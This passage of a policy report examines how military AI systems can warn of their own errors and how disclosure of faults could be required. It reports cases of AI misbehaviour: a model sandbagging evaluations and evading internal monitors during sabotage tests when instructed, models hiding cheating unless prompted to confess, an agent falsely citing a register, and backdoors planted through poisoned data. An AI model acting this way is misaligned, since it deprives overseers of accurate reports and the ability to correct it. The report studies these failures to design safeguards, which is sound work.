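After Minab, feedback has been slow even though the error was obvious. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that investigators examined targeting records, communications and computer logs. They submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to an official cited by Egypt Independent. Egypt Independent's account attributes the later delay to failures that went back years and involved many layers. Staff can learn from an unpublished report if their superiors share it, but nothing public shows whether this has happened.

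### Distrusting a system that is right

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues give the USS Vincennes as an example. They write that Aegis correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian and that the crew rejected this. But the display was hard to read, so the crew may have misunderstood the system rather than distrusted it.

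Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people lose trust in a system after it fails, even if it is normally very reliable. The Air Force's response to the Patriot friendly-fire deaths is an example of this in an organisation. Its ban on firing without permission was understandable, but if another missile had come, the ban might have led to the deaths of the people Patriot was there to protect.

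Cases in which operators wrongly distrust a system may be underreported. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people blame others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action, even when the results are the same. An inquiry is therefore more likely when a crew fires on a false alarm than when an analyst ignores a correct alert and a launcher escapes. Training that only teaches operators to doubt the machine could lead them to ignore correct alerts instead of acting on false ones.

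### Losing the skill to check

People who rely on a system may lose the skill to do the work themselves, or never learn it. Suppose software and an analyst both search for launchers. The software misses 20% of them, the analyst misses 15%, and their mistakes are independent, so together they miss 3%. If the analyst gets out of practice and misses 30%, together they miss 6%. The number of missed launchers has doubled although the software has not changed, so testing only the software would not reveal the cause.

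The evidence that AI causes such a loss in armed forces is thin. Wharton researchers found that people scrutinise language models' answers less and less, which they call "cognitive surrender". Their finding is about how people behave while they have the tool, and doesn't show that they would do worse after losing it. A 2026 paper from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which Defense One also describes, argues that language models make their users think more alike. Morteza Dehghani, who co-wrote it, worries that experienced analysts will stop using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions. His concern is plausible, but it is not evidence that this has happened.

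Military skills can also decline for reasons unrelated to AI. The Army cut Patriot training after 1991, and the retired general who first led Project Maven said that targeting had lost its appeal as a career by 2017, before Maven was in wide use. To measure the effect of AI alone, a military could randomly assign analysts to work with or without it for six months, then have both groups search the same pictures unaided. It would also need to test both groups beforehand, so that it did not blame the software for weaknesses the analysts already had.

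## How a system can be built to report its own poor operation

Operators often lack the time or information to check a system, so it would help if the system warned them when its answer might be wrong. Pilots who navigate by satellite already have equipment that does this.

### Integrity monitoring in aviation

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. It has to find three coordinates and the error of its own clock, so it needs at least four satellites. If one of the four broadcasts slightly wrong information, the receiver calculates a wrong position and cannot detect the error. With a fifth satellite, the receiver can check whether all the signals agree on one position, and it warns the pilot if they differ by more than a threshold. With a sixth, it can also work out which satellite is faulty and ignore it.

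Engineers use the term integrity monitoring for checks that let a system report its own poor operation. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) defines integrity as the trust a user can place in the system's information, including the system's ability to give timely warnings. Accuracy requirements in civil aviation usually cover 95% of errors, while integrity requirements cover between 99.999% and 99.9999999%, because a single large error near the ground can kill everyone on board.

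The receiver cannot know its true error. It calculates a protection level instead, which is a bound that the error will exceed only with a very small, agreed probability. The alert limit is the largest error that is acceptable for the manoeuvre. When the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the pilot must get a warning within a set time. Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset (2006), in *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO*, give the formula for the vertical protection level (VPL) in systems that use ground stations to check the satellites:

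VPL = K · √(Σ_i S_i² · σ_i²)

Here σ_i is the uncertainty in the measured distance to satellite i, and S_i is how strongly an error in that distance affects the calculated height. K is 5.33 for an approach to landing, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 10 million. If the square root comes to 3 metres, the protection level is 16 metres. This is below the vertical alert limit of 20 metres for one type of approach, so the pilot can continue. If the square root rises to 4 metres, the protection level is 21 metres and the pilot gets a warning within 6 seconds, even if the true error is only 1 metre. Far from an airport, the rules can allow a horizontal error of 4 nautical miles and up to 5 minutes to give a warning.

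The formula assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero, but real errors may include more extreme values. Roturier and colleagues report that the international experts who set the standard found no general solution, so they made each system's designer responsible for proving that the bound holds. The European system, EGNOS, also has two independent processing chains, one of which checks the other. Separate manufacturers developed the reference stations that feed them, so a single design fault is less likely to affect both.

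### What would play each part in an AI system

The collateral-damage estimate from the beginning, where the system returned 3 deaths instead of 12, shows what an AI system would need.

| Part | Satellite navigation | Collateral-damage estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant evidence | A fifth satellite | A population register, a recent photograph and phone data |
| Bound | The largest plausible position error | The largest plausible number of deaths |
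| Limit | The largest error acceptable for the manoeuvre | The number of deaths above which the commander would refuse |
| Time to alert | 6 seconds to 5 minutes | Before the commander approves the strike |
| Accepted risk | 2 in 10 million per approach | For the military to decide |

If the commander's limit was 10 and the system had returned "3, but possibly as many as 15", the commander would have known that the estimate was too uncertain to use. The 15 is hard to calculate. Engineers know where the satellites are and have measured the errors in their signals, but nobody has an equally good description of the errors an image model makes in haze. Developers can still obtain partial warnings in several ways, but each depends on an assumption that may fail in war.

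### Confidence, unfamiliar pictures and sets of answers

The simplest method is to improve a classifier's calibration. Developers can divide all the classifier's scores by a constant before converting them to percentages, and choose the constant that gives the best calibration on pictures kept out of training. If they divide the scores by 2 in the earlier example, the classifier displays 74% for "launcher" instead of 94%. The order of the labels does not change, so the classifier is no more accurate. The correction assumes that pictures in the field resemble those used to choose the constant.

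Another method is to detect pictures unlike those in training. An image model turns each picture into a list of internal numbers before it chooses a label. Developers store these lists for the training pictures and measure how far each new picture's list is from the nearest stored lists. They might set the warning threshold so that 99% of ordinary pictures fall below it and the other 1% cause false warnings. A milk tanker that the classifier labels as a launcher may be far from every launcher in the training set.

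This detector works only if an unfamiliar object also produces unusual numbers inside the model. If the model has learned to measure little except length and roundness, the tanker's numbers will be close to those of real launchers, and no warning will appear. A decision can also be wrong when the picture is familiar. In Minab, the database entry for an ordinary building was out of date, and nothing in a picture of the building would have triggered a warning.

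Conformal prediction, which *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces to work by Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the 1990s, replaces the single answer with a set of answers. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, α. If Y is the true answer for a new input X, and C(X) is the set, the method guarantees that

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose α is 10% and developers have 99 labelled pictures that they did not use in training. For each picture, they subtract the classifier's percentage for the true label from 100%, so a high result means the classifier did badly. They sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest, which might be 85%. For each new picture, the system then lists every label with a percentage of at least 15%, since those labels would have a result of 85% or less. A picture with 94% for "launcher" gets one label. A picture with 60% for "launcher",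 30% for "truck" and 10% for "tank" gets two, which shows the analyst that the system has not narrowed the answer to one label.

The guarantee holds because, if the new picture comes from the same source as the 99, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, and so has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The method requires only exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) explains as the condition that reordering the data would not change their joint probability. It works however accurate the classifier is and whatever its errors look like. Snow that arrives after the 99 pictures were taken breaks this condition. In the earlier example, snow left the classifier's percentages unchanged, so the set would be unchanged too, and the analyst would still see only the label "launcher".

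The guarantee is also only an average over all pictures. If 1% of objects are launchers, a system could leave "launcher" out of the set for every real launcher and still include the true label 99% of the time. Developers can reduce this problem by calibrating launchers separately, if they have enough labelled examples. But they cannot get a guarantee for every individual case. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that, without assumptions about the data, the only way to get one is to include every possible answer, which would make the set useless.

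### Independent monitors and the age of data

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks a system's output while it is in use. For example, before a report may cite the population register, a monitor could check the register's own log for a matching query. The monitor does not have to estimate how many people live near the target, so it can be much simpler than the system it checks.

Roturier and colleagues give a formula for how good a monitor must be. The share of errors it may miss equals the accepted rate of undetected errors divided by the rate at which errors occur. If 1% of proposed targets are wrong and a commander accepts one undetected wrong target in 10,000 proposed, the monitor may miss only 1% of the wrong targets. This assumes that the errors in use resemble those the developers tested the monitor on. If the monitor is a second image model trained on the same pictures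 as the first, it may do well in tests and then fail in the same haze.

Checks on source data are simpler still. The software can record when somebody last verified each database entry and warn when the entry is too old. If 1% of sites change their use each year, an entry has about a 2% chance of being wrong two years after it was verified, so a command that accepts a 2% risk should verify each site every two years. Satellite receivers similarly treat their stored almanac, a rough description of the satellites' orbits, as valid for up to 180 days.

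The date on an entry has to record a check against the real world. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times after 2019 without correcting its entry. If the software had reset the date at each review, the entry would have looked up to date on the day of the strike. A consistency check likewise needs a source that does not copy from the database. Whether Palantir's later tools for Maven use such a source is not public.

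### DARPA's programme on machines that assess themselves

In January 2019, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML). DARPA (2019) explained that autonomous systems could not tell their users in real time when weather or lighting had made them less competent. It wanted learning systems that would continuously assess their own performance. DARPA planned three years of research and one year of demonstrations, according to Military Aerospace's *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*. It now lists the programme as complete.

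*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes one such system, software that the defence contractor BAE Systems built to assess an image model. The image model estimated distances to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. A simulator produced 80,000 pictures in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and the software learned which conditions affected the model's performance. It also grouped the patterns of activity inside the model into "strategies". If the model switched in the dark from its usual strategy to one it had used only in sunshine, the software could infer that something was wrong, before anyone knew whether the estimated distance was right.

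| Measure | What BAE measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether the software identified the conditions that affect performance | More than 95% |
| Correctness | Whether it predicted the strategy the model would use | 90% for a single strategy; 100% for the likely mix of strategies |
| Fidelity | Whether performance fell within the predicted range | 80% with a simple summary of conditions; 99% with the full description |
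| Reliability | Whether the model met the operator's requirements | No figure given |

The results are promising, but BAE was reporting on its own software, and all the pictures came from one simulator. The results do not show whether the software would recognise a condition that nobody had thought to simulate. The difference between 80% and 99% also matters for operators, because a busy officer would probably read only a short summary.

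BAE based the fidelity figure on the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes (1 for success, 0 for failure). A perfect forecaster scores 0. A program that always predicts a 90% chance of success and succeeds 25% of the time scores 0.61 (0.25 × 0.1² + 0.75 × 0.9²). If it always predicted 25%, it would score 0.19 without being any better at the task. Planer and Sierchio do not explain how they turned this score into a percentage.

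### Experiments with robots that report their confidence

A robot can estimate its chance of success by simulating the task many times before it starts. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested whether such an estimate helps people. They recruited 155 people online to guide a simulated robot past craters and debris to a goal. Participants could steer by hand, let the robot drive or abandon the task. For each course, the robot ran 100 simulations and converted the results into one of five grades, from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants saw these grades, others saw random ones, and everyone also did some tasks without seeing a grade.

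Teams failed significantly less often with genuine reports than with none. People also abandoned more tasks when they had a report, so part of the improvement may have come from giving up on hard courses. Giving up is often the right choice with an expensive robot, but it leaves the cargo undelivered. Reported trust in the robot rose only slightly, and the rise could have been due to chance.

People tended to follow the robot's grade whether or not it was accurate, so even a random "very good" led them to let it drive. A system with poor self-assessment could therefore be more dangerous than one with none, because its reports would direct people's attention away from the tasks that needed it.

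An estimate made before a mission can also go out of date. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, had a simulated robot predict what it would see at each step and compare this with what it then saw. They measured the mismatch with a surprise index, which is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. For example, the robot's model might give a 50% chance of seeing no craters, 28% for one, 14% for two, 6% for three and 2% for four. If the robot sees two, the index is 8% (6 + 2) and it carries on. If it sees three, the index is 2%, which is below the researchers' threshold of 5%, so the robot simulates the rest of the task again and reports a new confidence level.

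Each method made 100 delivery attempts in each environment. Reassessment made no difference when the obstacles stayed where the robot's map showed them. But when the researchers moved the obstacles without updating the map, the robot that reassessed itself made significantly more deliveries than one that relied on its first estimate. The outdated map is a small-scale version of the problem at Minab, but the robot had sensors observing the ground. A targeting system could detect an outdated entry in this way only if it also received new observations of the site.

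In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) list five things a system should assess to judge its own competence: the likely outcome, the quality of its planning, the quality of its model of the world, the match between its goal and the user's, and its past experience. They have worked out detailed calculations for only the first two. In several of the military cases, the most important assessments are among the other three, such as whether the system's model of the world is still accurate. The researchers also warn that the data for a self-assessment come largely from the system's own version of the task and "may be untrustworthy to start with". For example, if a robot simulates a route 100 times on the wrong map, all 100 simulations will be wrong, but the robot may still report high confidence.

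### Teaching a language model to decline or confess

Developers can train a language model to abstain when it is unsure. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. Answering then raises the model's expected score only if the probability of being right is above k ÷ (1 + k). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 9, more than 90%. A military buyer could choose a high penalty for claims about nuclear cargo and a lower one for summaries of routine news.

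The method assumes that the model's internal estimate of its own accuracy is good. It also gives analysts fewer answers, as with the cautious model that declined about half the questions on SimpleQA. Abstaining has no benefit if analysts switch to a chatbot that always answers.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get a model to report its own misconduct. After the model answers, the system prompts it for a separate confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. During training, a separate program scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore earn a high score for admitting it.

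In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and did not confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's definition suggests that this is a share of all answers, in which case the model failed to confess to a larger share of its violations. For example, if half of the answers broke an instruction, the model would have hidden or overlooked 8.8% of the violations. In another experiment, OpenAI used a scoring program that the model could fool. The model learned to cheat on its answers, but its confessions became more honest, and by the end it confessed to nearly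 all its violations.

Almost all the missed violations were missed because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not recognise its mistake. This is good evidence against deliberate concealment in these tests, but it also shows which errors the method cannot catch. If the chatbot in the Chinese ship case wrongly inferred the purpose of the cargo, it might have confessed nothing, because it could not identify any instruction it had broken. The list of uncertainties might have been more useful if it had included the fact that the manifest did not give the purpose of the goods. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and did not train models with the method at large scale.

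### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or a second program can read these steps and look for a plan to cheat or a sign of doubt. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that the Pentagon could require suppliers to provide faithful, readable reasoning and to declare where they cannot. The method assumes that the written steps reflect the calculation that produced the answer and the model does not adapt them to the reader.

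This assumption became weaker in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Astra was less monitorable at most output lengths, according to the system card as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

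OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide. It also considers Astra better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flags came from a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, the drop could also mean that the monitor caught less. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model without relying on its chain of thought.

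Models' reasoning may keep getting harder to read. Astra uses a looped design, which passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before it writes anything down. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. A military that relies on reading a model's reasoning should therefore test whether it still can with each new version.

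### What fifty false warnings cost

In the Minab example, 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong. A monitor that catches 80% of the wrong targets and has a 5% false-alarm rate gives 8 true warnings and about 50 false ones. A target with a warning has about a 14% chance of being wrong (8 ÷ 58). A target without a warning has about a 0.2% chance (2 ÷ 942), down from 1% before the check.

Whether the monitor helps depends on how the staff use it. Suppose they would have caught 8 of the 10 wrong targets without it. If they now examine only the 58 targets with warnings, they can still catch at most 8, so they save a great deal of work but do not make the campaign safer. If they dismiss one of the true warnings because most warnings are false, they catch fewer wrong targets than they would have without the monitor. To catch more, they must also keep examining some of the other 942 targets.

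Adding a second monitor with the same error rates changes the balance. The figures below are averages and assume that the two monitors make mistakes independently.

| Rule | Wrong targets caught | Wrong targets missed | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 8 | 2 | About 50 |
| Two monitors, and either can raise a warning | 9.6 | 0.4 | About 97 |
| Two monitors, and both must agree | 6.4 | 3.6 | 2 or 3 |

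The second rule is probably best for planned strikes, because staff have days and catching nearly every wrong target is worth 97 extra reviews. A Patriot crew with one minute could not investigate so many warnings, but it might accept a rule that only delays firing.

Such a monitor would fall far short of aviation's standards. Designers of satellite receivers allow about one false alarm in 15,000 checks, and at that rate the 990 correct targets would probably produce none. Two missed targets in 1,000 is 10,000 times the rate that aviation accepts, which is 2 in 10 million approaches. The comparison is rough, since one rate is per target and the other is per approach.

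A pilot who gets a warning can use other instruments or break off the approach. A targeting officer needs similar alternatives, such as postponing the strike or counting by hand. Most warnings will be false, and an officer without an alternative will be under pressure to assume that each one is.

### Which faults a system can report

A self-report is least reliable when the fault also affects the information the report is based on. The five causes of the wrong collateral-damage estimate differ greatly in how much they affect that information.

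| Failure | Most useful warning | Why the system's own report may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Poor performance: haze hides three of the four houses | Detection of unfamiliar pictures; a recent photograph or register as a second source | The haze may not affect the numbers that the detector uses |
| Hacking: forged messages claim that families have left | A monitor that verifies who sent each message; a different kind of sensor | The attacker can design the message to look familiar and consistent |
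| Bias: twenty people share five phones | Comparison with real populations, district by district | The system uses the same phone counts to judge its own accuracy |
| Sycophancy: the analyst asks for confirmation | A second, neutral question to a separate copy of the model | The question can also raise the model's stated confidence |
| Deception: the agent cites a register that never replied | A query log that the agent cannot alter | The agent that made the false claim also writes the report |

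Self-assessment is most promising when conditions such as haze cause poor performance, because no adversary is trying to conceal the problem. The system can often detect that conditions have changed even if it cannot give the right answer. In 2003, Patriot's computer could have done something even simpler and displayed two known limits next to the missile symbol. The battery had no codes for the unencrypted identification mode, and a friendly aircraft descending to land might fit the criteria for a missile. Displaying these limits would have required no machine learning, though somebody would have had to recognise beforehand that they mattered.

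An attacker can try to fool the monitor as well as the system. If the attacker has planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data, the model may give the wrong label with high confidence because it learned that label in training. A detector that compares new pictures with the same data may also miss the trigger, because the data contains it. The monitor therefore needs different data, and preferably a different supplier, as with the two processing chains in EGNOS.

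The system cannot warn of bias until staff have measured it across many estimates. They can then program a warning, such as a notice that estimates for poor districts have been too low by a factor of four.

Confessions might reveal some sycophancy and deception, and OpenAI's results suggest that a model will often admit to misconduct it hid in its answer. But a confession is still the agent's own statement, so a command can use it to decide where to look first but should rely on the independent log to establish what happened.

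A military can test any of these warnings by planting known faults. Before a campaign, testers could add 50 wrong targets to a list, 10 for each kind of failure, and count how many of the wrong targets and how many of the correct ones the system flags. If it flags 9 of the 10 targets based on hazy pictures but none of the 10 based on forged messages, the commander will know that the absence of a warning means little when the enemy can insert messages into the system.

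## How disclosure of poor operation could be required

Engineers could build many of these warnings today, but few rules require anyone to build them or pass them on. The rules for US forces depend on who must inform whom.

| Who would disclose to whom | Main rule for US forces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The system to its operator | A Pentagon directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to show their status | Software that recommends targets but does not control a weapon |
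| The supplier to the buyer | Mostly whatever the contract requires | Any general duty to report error rates |
| The unit to its command | Personnel must report possible violations of the law of war | Faults that broke no law or that somebody caught in time |
| The armed force to Congress and the public | Annual reports to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons | Decision-support systems |

### From the system to its operator

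The 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a person has selected. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's interface, which must show the system's status and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.

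But "status" is vague. A display showing that the radar is working and the launcher is loaded arguably meets the requirement, even if it gives no sign that the label on the screen is often wrong. The Patriot crew in Kuwait could have had such a display and still fired on the Tornado.

The directive omits decision-support systems, so an image classifier must meet its requirements when used in a missile but not when used in software that recommends targets to an analyst. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to such software, name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI helped choose the target, and have people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. Unless the accountable person has the time and information to find errors, they would be blamed for errors they could not have caught.

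Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means as a related gap and recommends updating the definitions. This would probably be the quickest remedy, because the Pentagon can amend a directive without Congress, but it could withdraw the amendment just as easily.

### Testing within 30 days

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable ones available, within 30 days of their release. It also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that a presidential memorandum of 5 June repeated the deadline. The memorandum also calls for reliable and controllable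 AI, but it does not assign any office or funding to this.

A month can be long enough for a serious test if the Pentagon has enough testers and prepares the cases in advance. To be 95% confident that a model makes a certain error in fewer than one in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 cases in a row without that error. If a specialist takes ten minutes to establish the right answer for each case, 3,000 cases take 500 hours. Separate sets for clear weather, haze and snow take 1,500 hours, or about nine people working full time for a month. The testers could reuse the cases for the next model, as long as suppliers never see them.

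The Pentagon seems to be short of both military benchmarks for AI and staff to carry out testing. Its guidelines for testing AI lack an active collection of benchmarks based on military work, according to CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*. Only about 2% of the benchmark studies that CSIS found concerned defence. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office by about half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department relies on suppliers to assess their own products. They also claim that nobody, even inside the Maven programme, can say how many of its identifications in the Iran war were correct. As outsiders they cannot be sure of this, but the Pentagon appears to have published nothing that contradicts it.

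Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 provides for a team from different parts of the Pentagon to assess AI models and develop a standard method for doing so. The act also provides for a protected test environment and a committee to assign responsibility for AI oversight. By August, the deadlines for all three had passed and the Pentagon had established none, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Even a good method would help operators only if another rule required somebody to give them the results.

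The 2027 act could contain such a rule, but its future was uncertain in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's version, which would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with authority over operational tests. The organisation that wanted to use a system would also judge whether it was ready. The provision is about autonomous systems, so it may not affect software like Maven.

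### From the supplier to the buyer

A contract usually determines what a supplier must tell the Pentagon about its product's faults. It can also make the government responsible for the quality of the data, as Palantir says its Maven contract does. The rules are more specific for AI that helps to write software. Under an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, software teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and people must approve AI changes to safety-critical functions. Suppliers must let officials audit how staff use the AI service. If analysts had been required to attach a similar record to intelligence reports, the officers who received the report on the Chinese ship would have known about the chatbot.

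Liability law already gives suppliers some reason to disclose dangers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a military contractor can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers that the contractor knew of and the government did not. But the contractor has to warn only of dangers it knows about, and one that never tests its product in haze will have no known danger there to report. The defence also may not cover a commercial language model, because the government did not specify its design.

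Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that suppliers provide readable reasoning and declare where people cannot interpret a system. The first proposal has become less promising since Astra, but the second does not depend on the model's honesty. The declaration could also cover ordinary performance, stating, for example, that the software was trained on clear-weather photographs, found only one of four houses in haze and has never been tested in snow. A general warning like GenAI.mil's reminder would not be enough.

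An article in Small Wars Journal would also require a documented history of the training data, measurements of how well the system withstands attack, and unalterable logs of everything the sensors and the model received. A supplier that could not show that its data was sound and pass adversarial tests would get no money for operational use. The logs are especially valuable because investigators need them to tell whether a sensor, the model or a person caused an error.

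The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk civilian systems to tell users how accurate the systems are and what conditions may make them fail, and to report serious incidents to the authorities. But the Act exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It could therefore require a company to warn a hospital about its image software without requiring the same warning to an army. The Act's preamble describes international law as the more suitable framework for military AI.

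### Anthropic's warning about its own model

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked for two exceptions. In February 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe current frontier models, including its own, were "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons", and that it regarded mass surveillance of Americans as a violation of their rights, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

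On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The war with Iran began the next day, and Central Command used Claude in it. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to exclude its products from defence contracts.

Anthropic challenged both designations in court. In August, a federal court in California struck one down, partly because it found that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges considered only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and did not think the law required hostile intent.

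The appeals court cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency as evidence of a risk, along with Anthropic's objection that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. It also relied on the company's ability to influence the model through training and updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment.

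The Pentagon's worry was partly reasonable, because people may die if a model refuses a request during an operation, and a commander needs to know beforehand whether this could happen. A refusal is visible, though, while a commander may not notice a wrong target. Anthropic's fear that the model would do the wrong thing and the Pentagon's fear that it would do nothing were both claims about reliability, but neither side appears to have published a failure rate.

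Anthropic also wanted the contract to forbid the uses it objected to, which goes further than warning about them. A supplier could instead declare a product unreliable for some purpose and leave the decision to the buyer. The appeals court's ruling does not clearly penalise such a declaration, but suppliers may still decide it is safer to keep quiet. Seventeen former national security officials told the court on 20 October that no company can promise safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes "invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. In November, a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's public statements about the dangers of AI in support of the Pentagon, as Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

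The June memorandum strengthens this incentive by requiring the government to end contracts with companies that limit how it can use their technology. Kane and Chaudhry see problems with letting private companies set such policy, but they warn that the Pentagon is now selecting for suppliers with fewer limits while it cannot verify what any of them deliver. Limits alone may not explain Anthropic's treatment, because OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two companies may have worded or negotiated their limits differently.

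Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by that month. What staff had learned about Claude's weaknesses may not apply to its replacements, so they would have to redo much of their testing.

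### From the unit to its command

Pentagon policy requires personnel to report possible violations of the law of war through the chain of command. This rule does not cover an AI error that breaks no law. It would probably not have required anyone to report the false identification of the Chinese ship's cargo, since officials caught it before the boarding.

Civil aviation treats such near misses as useful evidence. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

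A military version would need an office outside the reporter's chain of command, with staff cleared to read secret material. An analyst who corrects the software's estimates by hand in hazy conditions could then report the fault without displeasing a superior, and the office could warn every other unit that uses it. Someone would also have to be responsible for acting on reports. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab recorded them, but the note stayed in a separate tool.

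The number of reports would not show how often the software fails. Suppose it makes 100 errors a month, of which staff notice 10 and report 3. If legal protection encourages them to report 8, a careless commander may think the software has got worse, even though it still makes 100 errors. The 90 errors that staff don't notice would remain unknown, so the office would also need to check random samples of the software's output.

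Voluntary reports are not enough for the most serious faults. A contract could require the supplier to notify every military user within, say, 72 hours of discovering such a fault, and require units to notify the supplier. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare access, and had known about it for about a month of that time.

### From the armed force to Congress and the public

The defence authorisation act for 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The Pentagon could comply fully without mentioning any errors made by decision-support systems.

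*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. A hearing can embarrass the Pentagon into answering questions, but it does not create a lasting duty to disclose faults. Congress could create that duty by passing a law that requires the Pentagon to disclose, for each decision-support system used in targeting, the date of the last independent test, the error rates in each condition and the number of known serious errors.

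Congress can also get information from suppliers, but this may become harder. Trump has directed federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information and to work with it on those requests, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. This may make a company that depends on Pentagon contracts more reluctant to describe a fault. But the incoming Democratic majorities plan oversight that will include Pentagon contracts.

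### Legal reviews and the UN talks

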